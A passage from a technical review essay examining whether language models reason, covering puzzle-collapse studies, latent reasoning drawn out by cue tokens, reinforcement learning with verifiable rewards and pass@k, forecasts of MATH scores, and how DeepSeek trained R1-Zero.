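The objection about unsolvable puzzles is also correct, since six or more pairs cannot cross the river in a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases as well. Most models had already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually broke a rule after about four crossings. The formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives at most $2^{2n+1}$ arrangements for $n$ pairs and a boat, so the search for three pairs is small, with at most 128 arrangements.

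Claude's success on a 31-move puzzle and failure on an 11-move one support the third objection, that length is a poor measure of difficulty. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that how well a model can learn a puzzle also depends on how many moves are available and how local their effects are. But the same comparison is also evidence of imitation. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. This is less convincing for three pairs, because the puzzle is a variant of the well-known missionaries and cannibals problem. If the models had learned only the familiar version, changing the story and rules was enough to make them fail.

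Occasional wrong moves could explain some of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. To solve the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, half the time, a model must get 99.7% of its moves right. At that rate it would solve 92% of puzzles with five disks and 6% with ten. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate looks like a sudden collapse when the scores are plotted by number of disks.

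Shojaee and colleagues replied that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at temperature zero, where it always chooses the most probable token. This removes randomness, but the most probable move can still be wrong. Their better evidence against a constant error rate is that Claude got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12. In Blocks World, R1 collapsed at 4 blocks with the temperature at zero and at 30 blocks with ordinary sampling, so the collapse point is hardly a fixed limit on reasoning.

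Giving the models a written method did not help, and this finding is more damaging because they no longer had to discover one. They seem to have been unable to apply a known method reliably over many moves. *LEAD* (2026) returned to the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping with the best strategy in the prompt and identified the lack of recovery from mistakes as the bottleneck. In Dziri and colleagues' formula, this means $c$ is too small.

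People might also fail on puzzles this long. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, think it odd to demand flawless solutions to problems that most people couldn't solve. Few people could write out 1,023 disk moves without a mistake, though many could work out how to get three pairs across a river with pencil and paper. Shojaee and colleagues compared models only with one another on the puzzles, so we don't know how large the gap between models and people is. Their one comparison with people is on the AIME, where human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024 while the models did worse. This suggests that some of the 2024 problems were in the models' training data.

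### Which tests later models passed

Newer models have passed several of these tests. In 2024, GPT-4o and o1-preview handled new names and numbers, and o1-preview also handled extra conditions. GPT-5 got a perfect score on Hamm and Ajanovic's Blocksworld problems, the kind of task that GPT-4 failed in 2024. By late 2026, AI systems had also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so they cannot have needed a copy of the solution in their training text.

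These successes refute the strongest version of the imitation hypothesis, in which a model can solve only problems whose solutions it has more or less seen. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which a model combines familiar steps in new ways but becomes unreliable when the steps themselves are unfamiliar. Passing an old test is also weaker evidence than passing a new one, because later models may have been trained on the published problems.

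Some models still had difficulty with long problems, including Qwen3-32B in He and colleagues' test with rotations of an object. Every rotation is the same kind of step, so this failure resembles the ones on tall stacks and long expressions. However, Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized open model, so its failure is weak evidence about the best models of that year.

### Imitating a procedure and carrying it out

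Kempt and Lavie question whether imitation and reasoning are opposites. They treat reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that a system can meet this standard through its behaviour alone. Children learn much of their reasoning by copying others, and adults use many methods without knowing why they work. Kempt and Lavie therefore count a model as reasoning if it goes through the steps, builds on its own output and corrects itself, even if it understands nothing. They accept that such reasoning is brittle, because the model lacks common sense and experience of the world.

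The conclusion follows rather easily from their definition, and anyone who thinks reasoning requires understanding will reject that definition. But part of the argument holds without it, because imitating a procedure well enough is the same as carrying it out. Suppose someone watches a friend decode messages, then decodes others herself by moving every letter back three places. Unlike someone who copies out a solved cipher, she is imitating a procedure rather than a text, so she will get the right result for any message. It would be strange to say that she is only pretending to decode.

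"Well enough" has to mean that the imitation works on all the problems the procedure covers, apart from occasional slips. So tests on unfamiliar problems still matter if we accept Kempt and Lavie's argument, because we need them to find out whether a model has imitated the procedure or only the texts in which people used it.

A model that carries out a procedure may still lack some of the four marks of deliberate reasoning. The cipher experiments show that GPT-4 held intermediate results. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, it did about as badly as with no steps, so it needed the written letters. But it based its answers only partly on those letters, since it sometimes decoded them correctly and then answered with a more probable word.

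The puzzle experiments are better evidence that models consider and check alternatives. On medium-sized puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried wrong solutions first and found the right one later. It was much worse at using what it found. On easy puzzles it often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones, and on hard puzzles it often settled on an early mistake. Kempt and Lavie set a lower standard for reasoning than these four marks. They compare simulated reasoning to Kahneman's fast thinking, so their argument doesn't support the claim that the models had acquired System 2.

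People who follow a learned method don't always show all four marks either. A pupil who multiplies by rote keeps intermediate results and uses them but considers no alternatives, and we would still say that she can multiply. Like the models, she makes more mistakes on longer numbers, but she can usually still apply the method when a problem has two more digits than her textbook examples. By that standard, GPT-4-Turbo could follow coin flips, because it went far beyond four steps with few mistakes. It had learned only part of the method for simplifying long expressions, even though it could do every calculation in them.

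## Whether reasoning was there before prompting or training drew it out

To show that an ability was latent, an experimenter has to elicit it without teaching it. Worked examples can teach a method, as they seem to do for addition in base 9, so the best evidence comes from experiments that include no examples and give the model very little other information.

Choosing one of $N$ options takes $\log_2 N$ bits, which gives a rough estimate of the added information. An experimenter who picks one opening phrase out of 20 and uses it for every problem adds about 4.3 bits in total, none of them specific to any one problem. A checker that picks a correct answer out of 256 samples can add up to 8 bits for each problem. That is a lot for a contest like the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and takes only about 10 bits to state.

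### Chains of thought behind less likely first words

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave models only a question in the format "Q: [question] A:". With greedy decoding, the models usually answered immediately. Wang and Zhou then started a response with each of the ten most probable first tokens and decoded the rest greedily. Some of the ten responses contained a chain of thought, although the prompt did not include a request for one.

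In one problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and Kylar buys 16. Google's PaLM-2 Large answered $60 with greedy decoding, and most other openings also led to $60. One of the least likely openings led to a response that began "We can calculate", worked through the discount and reached the correct answer, $64.

A vote would have chosen $60, so Wang and Zhou selected by confidence. For each token of the final answer, they took the probability of the model's first choice minus that of its second, and averaged the differences,

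$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|\text{answer}|}\sum_{t \in \text{answer}} \left(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\right).$$

This was 0.029 for the greedy answer and 0.994 for the answer after the chain of thought. The most confident continuation contained a chain of thought for 88 of the first 100 GSM8K problems. The table gives the percentage of all GSM8K problems that each of two base models solved.

| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
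|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Vote over 10 ordinary samples | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Most confident of 10 openings | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 17.5 | 75.1 |

The selection rule doesn't use correct answers, so the models must have been able to write these chains already. Ordinary sampling missed most of them because the first token nearly always began a direct answer. The 2022 phrase therefore worked largely by getting the models past their first few words.

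The method revealed much less reasoning on artificial tasks. It raised PaLM-2's accuracy from 70% to 94% when a coin might be flipped twice, but only from 48% to 55% with four possible flips. On arithmetic with brackets, the model tended to calculate from left to right instead of in the correct order. Wang and Zhou did uncover a latent ability, but correct chains became hard to find once a solution took three or more steps. They concluded that worked examples had a "teaching" role on such tasks.

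### Two fixed tokens

Sophie Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, looked for a single opening that would work on every problem. They treated a response as an opening $c$ followed by a continuation $y$. For a prompt $x$,

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, c).$$

The first factor is how likely the model is to start with $c$, and the second is how it continues from there. If the experimenter supplies $c$, only the second factor matters.

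Their main models were Olmo-3-7B, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data, and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B base model. For each, they collected the 20 most probable openings of up to two tokens and sampled 16 continuations per opening on each of 30 practice problems. They kept the opening whose final answers agreed most, measured by entropy, which is 0 bits if all 16 answers are the same and 1 bit if they split evenly between two. This search also doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It selected a full stop with a blank line (a single token) followed by "Okay" for Olmo, and "Alright" followed by a comma for Qwen.

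The table shows pass@1 scores, in percent, for each base model with and without its cue, and for a version trained with reinforcement learning. AMC 2023 is a school contest easier than the AIME, and HumanEval is a set of programming tasks.

| Test | Olmo, no cue | Olmo, cue | Olmo, trained | Qwen, no cue | Qwen, cue | Qwen, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42 | 78 | 75 | 72 | 87 | 87 |
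| GSM8K | 45 | 86 | 61 | 84 | 95 | 95 |
| AMC 2023 | 31 | 60 | 66 | 46 | 72 | 71 |
| AIME 2024 | 12 | 23 | 35 | 10 | 30 | 27 |
| HumanEval | 50 | 70 | 69 | 86 | 83 | 89 |

Two tokens with no mathematical content improved Olmo's performance on MATH-500 as much as reinforcement learning had. On the hardest problems, those from AIME 2024, they produced only about half of the gain from training. Qwen's cue did match training on AIME 2024, but this was an easier comparison because Sophie Wang and colleagues had produced the trained version of Qwen themselves, using only 300 updates on the MATH training problems.

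The prompts in these tests already told the models to solve the problem step by step, an instruction like those used in 2022. The low scores without a cue therefore already reflect that instruction, which still left much of Olmo's ability unused.

Longer output explains only part of the gain. Olmo's average response grew from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens with the cue, but several other openings led to longer responses and lower scores. With "marginBottom", a web design term, after the blank line, responses averaged 11,540 tokens and accuracy was 33%. Ten random openings all produced longer responses than the model wrote without a cue, and scored between 27% and 47%. The cue also kept its advantage when Sophie Wang and colleagues cut off every response at the same length, for cutoffs of 1,000 tokens and above.

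The cue changed what the model wrote. Phrases that announce a check, such as "let me double-check", appeared in 97% of responses that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To". Checking is a mark of deliberate reasoning, but such phrases are only modest evidence that a model is reconsidering.

### What training changed

Sophie Wang and colleagues also tested the prediction that a little training would make a latent ability the default. Reinforcement learning for 300 updates raised the probability of Olmo's cue from 0.14 to 0.65 and of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. When the base and trained models were given identical text, their next-token probabilities differed most at the first two tokens of the response and stayed close for the rest.

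Small differences could still add up over thousands of tokens, so one version of Olmo wrote the opening and the other continued from there. The opening ended two tokens after the first blank line.

| Who wrote the opening | Who continued | MATH-500 problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

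When both models continued from an opening written by the base model, the trained model did hardly better than the base model. When they continued from the trained model's opening, the base model did as well as the trained one. On this test, reinforcement learning had taught Olmo how to start. Sophie Wang and colleagues also changed a single weight matrix to make the base model produce the cue by itself, and it reached about the same accuracy as the trained model without any training on problems. They did not repeat the swap of openings on the AIME, where training had added more than the cue.

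### Why "Okay" worked

Olmo's public training data suggested a reason for the effect. During mid-training, a late stage of pretraining, Olmo's developers had included synthetic reasoning traces (worked solutions written by other language models), and 83% of them began with the word "Okay".

To test whether this caused the effect, Sophie Wang and colleagues repeated a shortened version of mid-training on edited text. In one version, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. In a second, they also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers. They kept the starting weights, text order and all settings the same. Each cue in the table followed a full stop and a blank line, and the scores are percentages on MATH-500.

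| Cue | Original text | "Okay" became "chicken" | "Okay" also marked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| "Hmm" | 30.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

All the scores are low because this training used only a tenth of the usual text and the responses had a tighter length limit. In a run on the full amount of text, "Chicken" reached 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for the unedited model.

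One test problem was to factor $ab + 5b + 2a + 10$. When "Chicken" followed the problem, the model trained on the original text made up a problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited text continued with "so I need to factor the expression" and solved the original problem. In other contexts, it still used "chicken" to mean the bird or the food.

Sophie Wang and colleagues also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text. The instruction "Think duck duck goose" then scored 16.5%, up from 6.4%, while "Think step by step" scored 14.9%. The ordinary meaning of "duck duck goose" clearly did not cause the improvement.

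These results support both readings of the chain-of-thought gains. The ability was latent, because the same two tokens were used for every problem and so could not contain the solution to any of them. It was also tied to a kind of text, because the experimenters could choose which word triggered it by changing the text that word appeared with in training. Even if the cue just makes the model continue a document of the type "worked solution by a reasoning model", the model has to solve the problem to continue it correctly, as with long division.

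The model's reasoning depended less on particular words than the chicken experiment suggests. "Hmm" opened only 13 of 148,607 traces, yet it worked as well as "Okay". "Okay" also kept working after the first edit removed it from mid-training, probably because it was already an effective cue before that stage. The model seems to have associated thinking aloud in general with working through a problem.

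### Why the result does not carry over to GPT-3 and PaLM

Developers of many 2025 base models added reasoning traces to the training text. These traces often come from models trained with reinforcement learning, so a base model that learns from them may have picked up some of what reinforcement learning produced in those models. If so, its latent ability is poor evidence of what a model can learn from ordinary human writing.

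GPT-3 and the original PaLM came out before such traces were available. Among the models that Sophie Wang and colleagues tested, the closest comparison is Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024. They found no effective cue for it. Without worked examples, it scored at most 2% on MATH-500 with any opening. With four examples, it scored 18.7%, and every cue they tried lowered that score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra training on mathematical text, scored 63% without a cue and gained only 2 or 3 points from one.

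Wang and Zhou's experiments are more relevant to the 2022 models because Mistral-7B and PaLM-2 date from 2023. The experiments with invalid worked examples, in which the instruction-following GPT-3 wrote valid steps that its prompt had not shown, are also more relevant. Together, the results make it likely that the models of that time had some latent skill at school mathematics. They don't show that those models could produce the long, self-checking solutions that "Okay" drew out of Olmo.

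### Counting the problems a model can solve at all

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model a reward of 1 when an automatic check accepts its answer and 0 otherwise, and adjusts the weights to raise the average reward. It accounts for much of the performance of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. A separate dispute over whether it adds new abilities began after *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models at large values of $k$ in pass@k.

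An example with two problems shows the reason for a large $k$. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Average pass@1 has risen from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a $1 - 0.98^{256} \approx 99\%$ chance of solving B, while the trained model solves only A. Average pass@256 has therefore fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

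To estimate pass@k, Yue and colleagues drew $n$ samples per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection of $k$ contains at least one of them,

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With four samples, one of them correct, and $k = 2$, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so the estimate is one half.

In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentages solved.

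| Training updates | Test, 1 attempt | Test, 256 attempts | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 9.9 | 67.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 26.1 | 66.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 33.6 | 65.3 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 42.5 | 64.3 |

The pattern was similar for other models, for programming and for mathematics with pictures. Trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the AIME, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. On a set of 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

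Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. Their evidence for the narrowing is weaker, because three of the six training algorithms they compared slightly raised pass@256 on the 821 test problems, and all six slightly raised it on MATH-500. It is safer to conclude that training on this scale did little to widen the range.

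They also found that the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more typical solutions. This fits their account, but they tested it on only two AIME problems.

Distillation, in which a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one, gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought beat its base model at every $k$. Training on new text could evidently add ability that reinforcement learning in these experiments did not. The reasoning traces that Olmo's developers put into its pretraining matter for the same reason, since including them amounts to distillation before the base model is finished.

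### Stricter marking and longer training

One objection to pass@k is that it rewards lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per AIME problem. With that many attempts, a program that picked whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right answer to each problem, and would get about 19 of 30 problems right. A model's wrong answers are not spread so evenly, but one correct answer in 1,024 samples is still weak evidence that the model can solve the problem. If training removes lucky guesses, pass@k falls even though the model reasons as well as before.

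Checking the steps as well as the answer excludes problems that a model got right through invalid reasoning. Yue and colleagues did this by hand for some of the hardest problems. They first removed the AIME problems that the base model could sometimes guess without writing any steps, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model correctly answered seven. Six of the seven were clear cases, and five of those had at least one valid chain. The trained model correctly answered six, four of them with a valid chain. On GSM8K, the corresponding counts were 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained one. The base model was level or slightly ahead, but the samples are very small.

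The marking may also have been lenient. One of the base model's AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct concerns a town of 900 people and four kinds of possession. The model adds four numbers to get 1,924 when the sum is 2,024, and later writes 805 where it should have 905. Both figures are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when it subtracts one from the other, and it reaches the right answer, 73. A strict marker would reject this reasoning. Programming is a better test, because a program that passes a full set of checks is rarely a guess, and base models overtook trained ones there too.

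Another objection is that the training was too short or too narrow. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on a larger scale could eventually surpass the base model, and their 450 updates cannot settle the question. Between updates 150 and 450, the model's pass@1 rose by 16 points on the 2,000 training problems but by only 3 on new ones, which suggests that it was by then mostly learning those particular problems. Its falling pass@256 is therefore little evidence of what long training on a wide and changing supply of problems would do.

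Learning something entirely new this way is difficult. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training allows eight attempts, the chance of even one success is less than 1%, and without a success there is nothing to reinforce. Training on problems in a planned order could get round this, since easier problems may build skills that bring harder ones within reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such a curriculum can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

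That could happen without any new kind of step. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each right 30% of the time. It will solve the problem about six times in a million attempts, and pass@256 is about 0.15%. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the same problem 60% of the time. The base model could already get each step right some of the time, but it would be misleading to say that it could already solve the problem. Yue and colleagues note that, with enough attempts, even randomly chosen tokens would produce a solution. Whether an ability is latent is therefore a matter of degree, and anyone claiming that it is needs to state how many attempts and how much outside help they allow.

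Olmo's results are compatible with a real gain from training. With 16 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the base model with its cue solved 57% and the trained model 69%. On AIME 2025 the figures were 44% and 57%. But each set has only 30 problems, each figure is uncertain by about 8 points, and the base model might match the trained model with more attempts.

### Reaching trained performance without a checker

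In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Aayush Karan and Yilun Du resampled a base model's text and used the model's own probabilities to decide what to keep, so they didn't need the checker that pass@k requires. Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026) report in *NeuReasoner* that this method brought a base model to the single-attempt performance of its trained counterpart.

The result fits the view that reinforcement learning works by "sharpening", or concentrating probability on outputs that are already likely under the base model. If two solutions have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, raising both to the fourth power and rescaling gives 0.84 and 0.16. Sharpening can bring out a good solution only if the model already gives it a higher probability than the alternatives. Older models did not always do so. For PaLM-2, choosing the most probable of Wang and Zhou's ten continuations lowered accuracy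 on a sample of GSM8K from 44% to 37%.

Venhoff and colleagues looked inside the models and found, according to Sophie Wang and colleagues' summary, that reinforcement learning changed *when* a model uses reasoning computations that its base model already has. The results from swapping openings support this, since the base model could carry out the whole solution once it was given a suitable opening. Sophie Wang and colleagues caution that their own results come from reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. Longer, multi-stage training pipelines may add abilities that no opening could draw out of the base model.

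### Where elicitation fell short

Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check automatically. Javadov and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on a wider range of tasks, comparing a scaffold with the models' trained thinking mode. In the scaffold, thinking mode was off and the model chose two specialised prompts at each step, such as one for breaking up the problem and one for tracking other people's beliefs. The model answered each prompt separately and then combined the results.

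With this scaffold, the 32-billion-parameter model matched or beat its own thinking mode on mathematics, although the scaffold could also run Python code. It also did well on several psychology tasks, including one on updating probabilities from evidence. It did worse than the thinking mode on two tasks about uncertainty. In one, each pump of a balloon earns more but risks bursting it. In the other, the player chooses between machines whose payouts keep changing.

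This may mark a limit of elicitation, but the evidence is not strong. A scaffold may fail to bring out an ability because it is the wrong scaffold. The Qwen3 models had also been post-trained, so even with thinking switched off they were not base models. The scores were unstable too. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and people score 1, the plain 14-billion-parameter model averaged 1.18 across the tasks and the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 0.01.

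Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested more directly what pretraining leaves out. He trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens of filtered web text. He then gave them three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and asked about a birth year. No model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers did best, at about 50%, but lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts.

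A model might do better if it first wrote down the name linking the two facts, as in the example of France's capital. Even so, good scores on standard tests did not guarantee that these models could combine two short statements they were given. Allen-Zhu argues that such a skill can be hard to add after pretraining, and recommends mixing reasoning examples into the training text early. Developers who do so will deliberately build more latent reasoning into their base models.

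## How fast trained reasoning followed, and what it took

OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, fifteen months after Bengio suggested that System 2 abilities might take only a few years. By late 2026, AI had solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Progress was therefore about as quick as he suggested, at least for this kind of problem. Prompting explains only part of that progress, and training had already contributed more than prompting to the most surprising result of 2022.

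### What prompting was worth in training compute

A gain of ten points on one test is hard to compare with a gain of ten points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into the extra computing power that developers would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ reaches a certain score with the help of some method, and a model of the same family would need compute $C'$ to reach that score without it. The compute-equivalent gain is

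$$\frac{C'}{C}.$$

The estimate for chain of thought compares two sizes of PaLM on GSM8K. The 62-billion-parameter model solved 29.9% of the problems with written steps, while the 540-billion-parameter model solved only 18% when it answered directly. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about 9 times as much compute to train. Written steps therefore helped the smaller model more than a roughly ninefold increase in training compute would have. The exact gain is unknown because there was no larger PaLM to compare with.

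Chain-of-thought prompting needs no extra training, but Davidson and colleagues estimated that it makes a model up to ten times as expensive to run, because the written steps are up to ten times as long as the answers. A model's cost per token rises roughly in proportion to its size. The smaller PaLM with written steps would therefore cost about as much to run as the larger one without them, but less to train.

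The gain depended on the task. It was above 67 for joining the last letters of words and much smaller on several other tests. Newer models gained less than PaLM had. Davidson and colleagues warned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a method as useful overall as five times the training compute, which tends to improve a model at nearly everything.

Tree of Thoughts was the method that looked most like deliberation in 2023, and its value was the hardest to measure. Calculating a figure would have required scores from a larger model working without the search, but GPT-4 was already about the strongest model available. Running the search was estimated to take more than 100 times as much computation as a single chain of thought.

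### The forecasts for MATH

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, helped create MATH, a set of about 12,000 school competition problems. In August 2021, when the best score by an AI system was 6.9%, he commissioned professional forecasters to predict how high the best score would rise. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that they expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. On 30 June 2022, Google researchers published a score of 50.3%.

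The forecasters were not unusually pessimistic. Steinhardt had thought their prediction for 2025 surprisingly high, and someone had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what the models could do. The forecasting website limited how widely people could spread their probabilities, which may have made the forecasts too narrow. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a forecast without that limit, and the group gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

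Progress at recognising deliberately altered images, by contrast, was slower than the forecasters expected. A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out that scores on an older language test had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release, so a big early jump on a new benchmark had happened before.

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022). They then sampled many answers to each problem and chose the most common one. The table gives the percentage of problems that the 540-billion-parameter model solved.

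| Model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8.8 | 56.5 |
| With further training on mathematical text (Minerva) | 33.6 | 58.8 |
| Minerva with a vote over 64 samples (40 for GSM8K) | 50.3 | 78.5 |

On MATH, the further training added about 25 points and the vote about 17. On GSM8K, nearly all the gain came from the vote. The likely reason is that PaLM already had the knowledge for school word problems but not for competition algebra. Every row used prompts with worked solutions, so the table does not show how much the written steps contributed.

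Training also looks more important by Davidson and colleagues' measure, compute-equivalent gain. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva, which was further trained on mathematical text, solved 14.1% of MATH, more than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. That puts the compute-equivalent gain from the mathematical text at about 67.

A year later the record was 69.6%, set by a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained on mathematical text. OpenAI also had GPT-4 write solutions to the training problems, then trained the model on those that reached the correct answer. This was only supposed to give the solutions a uniform layout. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, suspected that it had also raised the score, because a similar procedure had taken another model from 74% to 82% on GSM8K. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards repeats much the same cycle of attempting, checking and training,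 thousands of times.

By then forecasters had adjusted their predictions, and the 69.6% score was near the middle of the range Steinhardt had predicted in July 2022. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, closed in January 2025 with a best score of 94.8%.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

OpenAI trained its model o1 to write a very long chain of thought before each answer. A December 2024 version solved 79.2% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3% for the company's ordinary model, GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish most details of the training. DeepSeek published the first full account of such training in January 2025.

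Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two models. They trained the simpler one, R1-Zero, directly from a base model, without showing it any solutions that people had written for this training. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Each round of training went as follows.

1. The training program selects 32 questions whose answers it can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with a set of tests.
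2. The model writes 16 responses to each question. A short instruction, the same for every question, tells it to write out its reasoning and then its answer.
3. An automatic check rewards each response for a correct answer and for keeping to the layout. It ignores the content of the reasoning.
4. The program compares each response's reward with the rewards of the other 15 responses to the same question.
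5. It adjusts the weights to make the better responses more probable and the worse ones less probable, with a limit on how far one round can change them.

If $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, the comparison in step 4 is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, there is nothing to compare, and the model learns nothing from that question.

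Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero for 10,400 rounds, during which it wrote more than five million responses. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% with a vote over several samples. On the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, its score rose from about 55% to 90%.

The responses also became much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between rounds 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after round 8,000. Guo and colleagues present this as reflection that the model developed by itself. The timing suggests that the length limit mattered too, because they doubled the maximum response length at round 8,200, and both response length and the AIME score jumped at that point.

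Guo and colleagues' best-known example is an algebra problem with nested square roots. Partway through, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. In the lines they print, the second attempt begins with the same step as the first, so the remark is poor evidence that the model had found a mistake. The rise in scores is better evidence that some of the new checking and backtracking helped, although nobody removed the backtracking to measure how much it contributed.

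R1-Zero could draw on its pretraining text for this way of writing. That text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues found that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. But the text only went up to July 2024, before o1 came out, so it can't have contained o1's long chains of thought. This makes R1-Zero better evidence about ordinary pretraining than a model like Olmo, whose developers deliberately added other models' reasoning to its training data.

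To make the final model, R1, Guo and colleagues first trained the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought, then applied reinforcement learning, then trained on about 800,000 examples, and finished with more reinforcement learning. This longer process helped a lot with programming and following instructions, but R1's AIME score of 79.8% was only slightly higher than R1-Zero's. On the 2025 AIME, held after R1's release, R1 solved 75% of the problems, compared with 80% for o1, 13% for GPT-4o and about 41% for the average human contestant. Memory of published solutions therefore explains little of its success.

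### From the outer program to the model's own text

R1-Zero writes out its reasoning steps, as in the chain-of-thought prompting of 2022, but omits most of the components that researchers added in 2023. The table compares it with Tree of Thoughts.

| Job | Tree of Thoughts | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a problem into steps | Designers do it for each puzzle | The model does it as it writes |
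| Proposing alternatives | The program requests several at each step | The model writes another when it leaves its first attempt |
| Judging unfinished work | The program collects ratings from the model | The model comments on its work in the text |
| Going back | The program returns to a stored partial solution | The model starts again further down the same text |
| Checking the final answer | A program, each time someone uses the method | A program, during training only |

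A search program keeps track of every branch it has tried, whereas a model has to find that information in its own text and can miss it. But the model no longer needs a designer for every new type of problem, and it can use what went wrong in one attempt when it makes the next. It also adjusts its effort to the difficulty of the problem. On 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens for easier problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest.

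Voting could not make up for the lack of this training. A vote over 64 samples raised GPT-4o's score on the 2024 AIME from 9.3% to 13.4%. GPT-4o solved 24.7% of the 366 competition problems with an average of 711 tokens, while R1 solved 61.8% with 8,793. A vote over 16 GPT-4o responses used about 11,400 tokens per problem, more than R1 used, but hardly improved GPT-4o's score. Guo and colleagues explain that the samples are independent, so none can build on another. DeepSeek-V3 would be a fairer comparison because it shares R1's base model. It solved 39.2% of the AIME, but they do not report a vote for it.

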